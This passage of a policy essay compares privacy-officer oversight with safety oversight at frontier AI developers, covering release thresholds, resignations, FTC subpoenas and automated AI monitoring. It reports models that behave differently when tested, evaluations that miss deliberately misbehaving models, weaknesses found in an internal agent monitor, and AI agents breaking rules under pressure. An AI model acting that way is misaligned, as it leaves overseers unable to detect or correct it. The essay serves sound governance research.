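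Mowshowitz expects developers to change or reinterpret a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. The company would then be deciding what its own rule means, which is legal endogeneity on a small scale. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress when it could have waited for clearer observations, which is some evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction.

### No clear case of a blocked release

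No publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a safety officer or committee stopping a release that the chief executive wanted. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, but its chief executive announced the pause. The company also has an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, only some of which involve safety, including that the model may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or too helpful to competitors.

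When Anthropic published its August risk report, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an external review of it. The trust may have been satisfied, or it may have known that METR was about to examine part of the report anyway.

The lack of a blocked release is as ambiguous as a high approval rate in privacy reviews. Outsiders would see no blocked releases whether an influential officer persuaded the chief executive in private or a weak officer never objected.

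Outsiders can more easily tell when a company breaks a promise to publish something than when it skips an internal review. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, anyone could see that the card was missing. The public will usually learn of a skipped review only if an employee or an evaluator reports it.

### Two resignations

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

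Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because his job let him compare what OpenAI knew with what it published. But a broken culture could mean that managers overruled safety staff, that employees were afraid to speak, or that everyone was too rushed. To judge whether oversight failed, an outsider would need to know what danger someone raised and how managers responded.

OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in one of those controls, the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

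Employees who leave don't necessarily think AI is more dangerous than those who stay do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and co-wrote the internal review of its pilot risk report, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He may be more optimistic than Coxon about what he can achieve from inside. If the most worried employees leave, they warn the public, but managers then have fewer people who will argue with them.

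### The FTC demands documents and testimony

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may obtain some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

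The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which it also used against Facebook and Twitter. If an AI company tells customers that it has a safeguard and the safeguard doesn't work, the FTC can treat this as deception without a law about AI. Internal emails and draft assessments could show whether employees objected to a release and how managers responded. But employees who expect a regulator to read their objections may stop writing them down.

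The FTC has not announced any findings, and a subpoena is not evidence that a company broke the law. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

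## How far privacy is a guide to AI safety

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies as it once investigated Facebook. But the record of privacy programs can predict how a safety officer at an AI developer will perform only if privacy officers and safety officers succeed and fail for similar reasons.

### Who draws the comparison

In May 2024 Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer (CPO) at the advertising company DoubleClick and at AOL, told Axios that CPOs' experience could guide the chief AI officers whom US government agencies were appointing. He said the new officers needed tools, staff and authority, and that without them "they can just be for show." But managers can withdraw all three, so an officer who has them could still lose influence as quickly as Twitter's privacy staff did.

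Troester-Falk argues that AI governance reuses tasks that privacy staff have done for years, such as checking suppliers and reviewing possible harms. In 2024, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, mapped its seven-part framework for privacy programs directly onto AI systems. The tasks are similar, but a company can reuse a procedure that never worked.

Scholars who compare the two fields are more worried. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Citing Lauren Edelman on personnel offices and Waldman on privacy, they warn that the new AI roles, committees and reviews can become symbolic compliance, and they think this may already be happening. Applying their warning to frontier developers is an extrapolation, because most of the studies cover older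 kinds of AI, only two report controlled experiments, and the researchers themselves call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure expands visible AI governance without a matching increase in control. The Spanish companies that responded to privacy fines with legal paperwork fit this hypothesis well, but Google's changes to Workspace after the Dutch regulator intervened do not.

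The most direct evidence comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), an interview study of 26 people working on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One scientist who joined a major project three months before launch recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team accepted the advice for other parts of the system but kept the disputed feature because it thought it would sell. Data protection officers (DPOs) describe much the same pattern.

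### What the two have in common

Nobody has settled how safe an AI model must be or what privacy "by design" requires of a product, so both kinds of oversight start from vague duties. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes uncertainty about the EU's AI Act as a practical problem for developers and auditors. Vagueness can strengthen an officer, as Bamberger and Mulligan argued, but only if outsiders can challenge the company's interpretation, and companies have an interest in limiting what outsiders see. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) gives an example from the consultation on the AI Act. Google wanted the law to prioritize technologies that protect privacy during data analysis, and noted that this would make it difficult to provide direct access to datasets. Google's privacy argument was legitimate, but accepting it would have made the company harder for regulators to check.

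Product teams in both fields also work to deadlines. A frontier developer's own framework makes safety tests part of the release schedule, whereas privacy staff often hear about a product late. But a delay can cost an AI developer far more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially.

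Companies usually pay the people who review them, too. Deng and colleagues note that even an outside evaluator isn't truly independent if the company chooses the assessment and controls its terms. Liu found that company-paid auditors seemed to do better work after a public body inspected them, so payment needn't ruin a review. Anthropic could drop one of METR's planned checks even though it paid METR no fee, which suggests that access may matter more than money.

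Finally, much of the harm falls on outsiders. Someone who catches an engineered virus may never have used the AI model that helped design it, so they can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Large customers can sometimes bargain on other people's behalf, as the Dutch government did with Microsoft over its employees' data, but they have less reason to negotiate over risks to strangers.

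### Reasons to expect better from AI oversight

An AI safety regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise than a privacy authority does. Only twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, whereas more than 700,000 organisations have registered DPOs. A regulator could place several evaluators inside each of the twelve, which no privacy authority could do for the companies it supervises. But a regulator with so few companies to supervise also depends on them more for expertise, and their number will grow if dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop.

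A second advantage is that AI safety staff can run tests that produce unwelcome results. A team can write a favourable impact assessment for almost any product, but a model that has just broken into a test network is harder to explain away. Researchers can also repeat such a test. However, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish normal models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Pistillo and most of the co-authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Tests of what a model can do are probably more reliable than tests of what it will choose to do, although a model could also hide an ability.

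Many people at AI companies care about the danger, but caring about privacy didn't give Waldman's privacy staff much influence over products. AI companies may be different because some of their engineers and executives share the concern, whereas Waldman's engineers often had a much narrower idea of privacy than the privacy officers did. Less encouragingly, Ahlawat and colleagues found that many AI ethics staff thought they should supply information and let product managers decide. The most worried employees may also resign, as Jacob Coxon did.

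The last advantage is that a disaster could ruin the developer. Facebook earned money for years while outside apps collected its users' data, but a company whose model helped kill thousands of people might not survive. Its managers therefore have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe. That reason is limited, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would lose money by paying $20 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though society as a whole would benefit.

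### Reasons to expect worse

Privacy officers can draw on decades of cases, so an experienced one knows that keeping former customers' data forever is hard to defend. Safety officers have no accepted figure for the probability of catastrophe at which a company must hold back a model. A company can set its own threshold in advance and let outsiders check whether it has crossed it, as METR did at Anthropic. But the threshold may be wrong, and the company can usually change it.

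Competition is also more intense in AI. Pistillo and colleagues quote developers who expect that an early lead could become lasting once models help build their successors. A company that believes this will fear that a three-month delay could put it behind permanently. Gomez and colleagues add that rivalry between the United States and China encourages governments to deal with risks after they appear instead of slowing development. The GDPR reduced a similar problem by binding competitors at the same time. A law could do the same for AI, but only among the developers it covers.

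Outsiders can see less of what AI developers do than of what app makers do. Researchers could catch app makers breaking their privacy promises because anyone can install an app and record its traffic. They can test a public AI model in a similar way, but not one that a company uses only internally. The company has good reasons to guard such a model against theft, so outsiders need either its permission or a legal right to see the model.

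Safety officers also have few past penalties to point to. DPOs told noyb that fines against other companies influence managers, but California's law on frontier developers and the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against those developers took effect only in 2026. Deng and colleagues found that merely expecting a law often led companies to formalise their AI policies and pay for governance staff, but those are also the changes most likely to be symbolic.

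The most serious difference is that an AI company may not get a second chance. Privacy programs have often improved after failures. German privacy officers gained staff after scandals, and Microsoft changed Office years after it began collecting employees' data. If a model's first major failure is a pandemic, improving the program afterwards won't help the victims. AI companies can learn from smaller incidents, as Anthropic did when it changed its testing after the 2026 break-ins, but such incidents prepare a company only for disasters that resemble them.

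### Letting AI review AI

Developers are also handing the work of reviewing AI to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read at most about one in a million of the total.

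Suppose 20 of the 100,000 flags concern something serious. If staff picked 50 at random, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 20. Instead, AI systems filter and summarise the flags before staff see them, so the quality of human review depends almost entirely on whether those systems put the serious cases at the top.

The argument for automation is that there is too much for people to read. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to take over many compliance tasks, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, watching for incidents and reporting to regulators. They suggest that governments could delay some safety rules until AI can do most of the compliance work, which would let them write stricter rules without severely burdening small companies. But such a rule would take effect too late if a dangerous model appeared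 before the tools to check it.

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that the cost of compliance work will fall almost to zero. He excludes the cost of changing a product or a company's conduct, and he thinks that reviews by a board or an oversight committee can't be fully automated. If he is right, automation will make symbolic compliance nearly free while substantive compliance stays expensive. The length of an impact assessment has been a weak sign that somebody thought about the product, but it won't be once software can write 30 careful-looking pages in a minute.

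Companies will feel growing pressure to automate the remaining human steps as well. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Removing the wait would cut a session to a fifth of its length, which makes each required human approval look like an obstacle.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI review can't replace human understanding unless someone has shown that the review is adequate. AI reviewers may share blind spots, which is one reason for caution. If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of problems will get past both. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 20%, in which case the second review adds nothing.

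AI reviewers may also give in to pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested AI purchasing agents on a rule that large purchases must come from certified suppliers. Most models always obeyed a strictly worded rule when they had no other incentives. They obeyed much less often when the instructions also described the penalties, and pressure from managers or other employees caused large failures. Buying supplies is very different from judging a dangerous model, but the result weakens the hope that an AI reviewer would resist the pressure that many DPOs report. A company could partly solve this by keeping the product team from contacting the reviewer, though the reviewer would still depend on whoever wrote its instructions.

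Human review has its own problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists several, including too much trust in automated results, fatigue from constant alerts and manipulation by the model's output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people appear to be in control but aren't. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to use their own judgement. Review by a tired employee who approves 300 AI summaries a day would fail most of these checks.

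The case for automation is strongest in detection, where AI can examine far more material than people can. A company could measure how well this works by secretly planting known problems and counting how many the AI reviewer reports. The case is much weaker for letting AI decide whether to release a model, because an AI reviewer that misjudges a model could then act on its own mistake. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make those decisions at frontier developers.

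### Which step the privacy evidence is about

The hypothetical company from earlier notices 80% of serious problems, passes 70% of those to someone with power, and acts on half of what arrives, so it fixes 28% of them. Perfect detection would raise that to 35%. Acting on 90% of what arrives, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to about 50%.

Both forecasts assume that changing one step leaves the others alone, which is rarely true. The extra problems that better detection finds are likely to be subtle and harder to explain to a manager. If half of them reach someone with power, who acts on a fifth of those, perfect detection raises the share of problems fixed only to 30%. But a manager who starts acting on warnings gives employees a reason to raise more of them. If this raises the probability of escalation from 0.7 to 0.85, the company fixes 61% of problems instead of 50%.

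The steps can also get worse together. A developer racing to release a model may shorten its tests, discourage employees from raising objections and ignore the objections it hears. Evidence about a single step therefore can't show how well a company's oversight works overall.

| Privacy evidence and its result | Step it informs | How well it applies to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews: officers describe real influence, and engineers see little of it. | Escalation and action | Fairly well, since AI ethics staff report the same lack of authority |
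| Surveys: many DPOs get a hearing, but most professionals expect assessments to have a predefined outcome. | Escalation and action | Well on pressure from colleagues, badly on lack of staff |
| Impact assessments: products changed when a powerful outsider demanded it. | Action | Well for specific safeguards, less well for risks that no setting can remove |
| Breach statistics: more security technology did not mean fewer reported breaches, but better auditing probably did. | All three combined | Badly for catastrophes, which are too rare to count, and better for small incidents |
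| Outside tests: companies often behaved worse than they said. | Detection by outsiders | Well for public models, badly for internal ones |
| Meta and Twitter: outside assessors missed major failures, and a program lost its leaders within weeks. | Detection, and whether oversight lasts | Well, because AI developers are also large, fast-moving and often led by founders |

Privacy research is most useful for understanding action, the step at which a manager has to give something up. Action depends mainly on authority and incentives, which don't change much between personal data and dangerous models. The research is least useful for understanding detection, because finding a hidden ability in an AI model is a scientific problem that privacy officers never had.

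### When a safety role should work

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a mathematical model of why companies settle for visible compliance. A supplier of AI chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on making it safer. It meets the minimum standard for being auditable, because customers require that, and goes no further. How much it does to reduce harm then depends on the consequences it expects:

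Safety effort = (penalty ÷ cost of safety) × (exposure through customers + exposure through independent audits)

In their example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the supplier does nothing. When customers can't easily switch suppliers and nobody audits independently, the supplier reduces this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero. By their formula, the audits would reduce it to zero even if switching stayed difficult. The zero depends on the numbers they chose, so the order of the results is more informative than their size. The model also assumes that regulators punish what auditors find, which didn't happen quickly when Protiviti reported gaps in Facebook's privacy program.

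The model and the privacy evidence together suggest conditions under which an internal safety role will change decisions, the first being power over releases. A safety officer will probably have more effect if an AI model can't be released until the officer agrees, and if anyone who overrules the officer must do so in writing to the board. If the officer instead has to persuade managers to stop a launch already under way, most reviews will probably end in approval with a few conditions that are easy to meet. A veto also creates a conflict of interest, so somebody else has to check the officer's approvals.

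Officers will also use a veto less often if the company can dismiss them for it. Without protection from dismissal, they would probably block minor releases and internal experiments but rarely the model that the year's revenue depends on. Outsiders could test this by comparing how often officers delay commercially important models and minor ones.

Reporting lines probably matter most when something urgent happens. An officer who can reach the board within a day, rather than only in an annual report, can still affect a launch. If the founder controls the board, direct access to it will probably make little difference unless the officer can also go to a regulator.

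Outside checks should work when the evaluators choose what to examine, test the systems themselves, and return to see whether the company kept its promises. If the company writes the list of controls, the evaluators will probably issue clean reports until something fails that the list didn't cover. Evaluators also need to be able to publish their main conclusion without the company's approval, even if they have to leave out technical details.

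Companies facing penalties are likely to produce whatever the regulator measures, even if that is only a risk report. Penalizing a company for leaving a known danger unfixed gives managers a reason to fix it, but also a reason not to learn about dangers. A regulator can counter this by being more lenient about problems that companies find and report themselves. No penalty can take more than a company is worth, which may be less than the harm from the largest disasters, so someone outside the company needs the power to stop a release beforehand.

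These conditions depend on one another. An officer with a veto but poor information will approve dangerous models in good faith, and an excellent evaluator won't prevent harm if the findings reach nobody with power. Researchers could check most of these predictions within a few years by following ordinary problems, such as faulty training data or a weak filter, from the first warning to the final decision. They can't do the same for catastrophes, and a company that handles many small problems well may still release a dangerous model when a competitor is about to overtake it.
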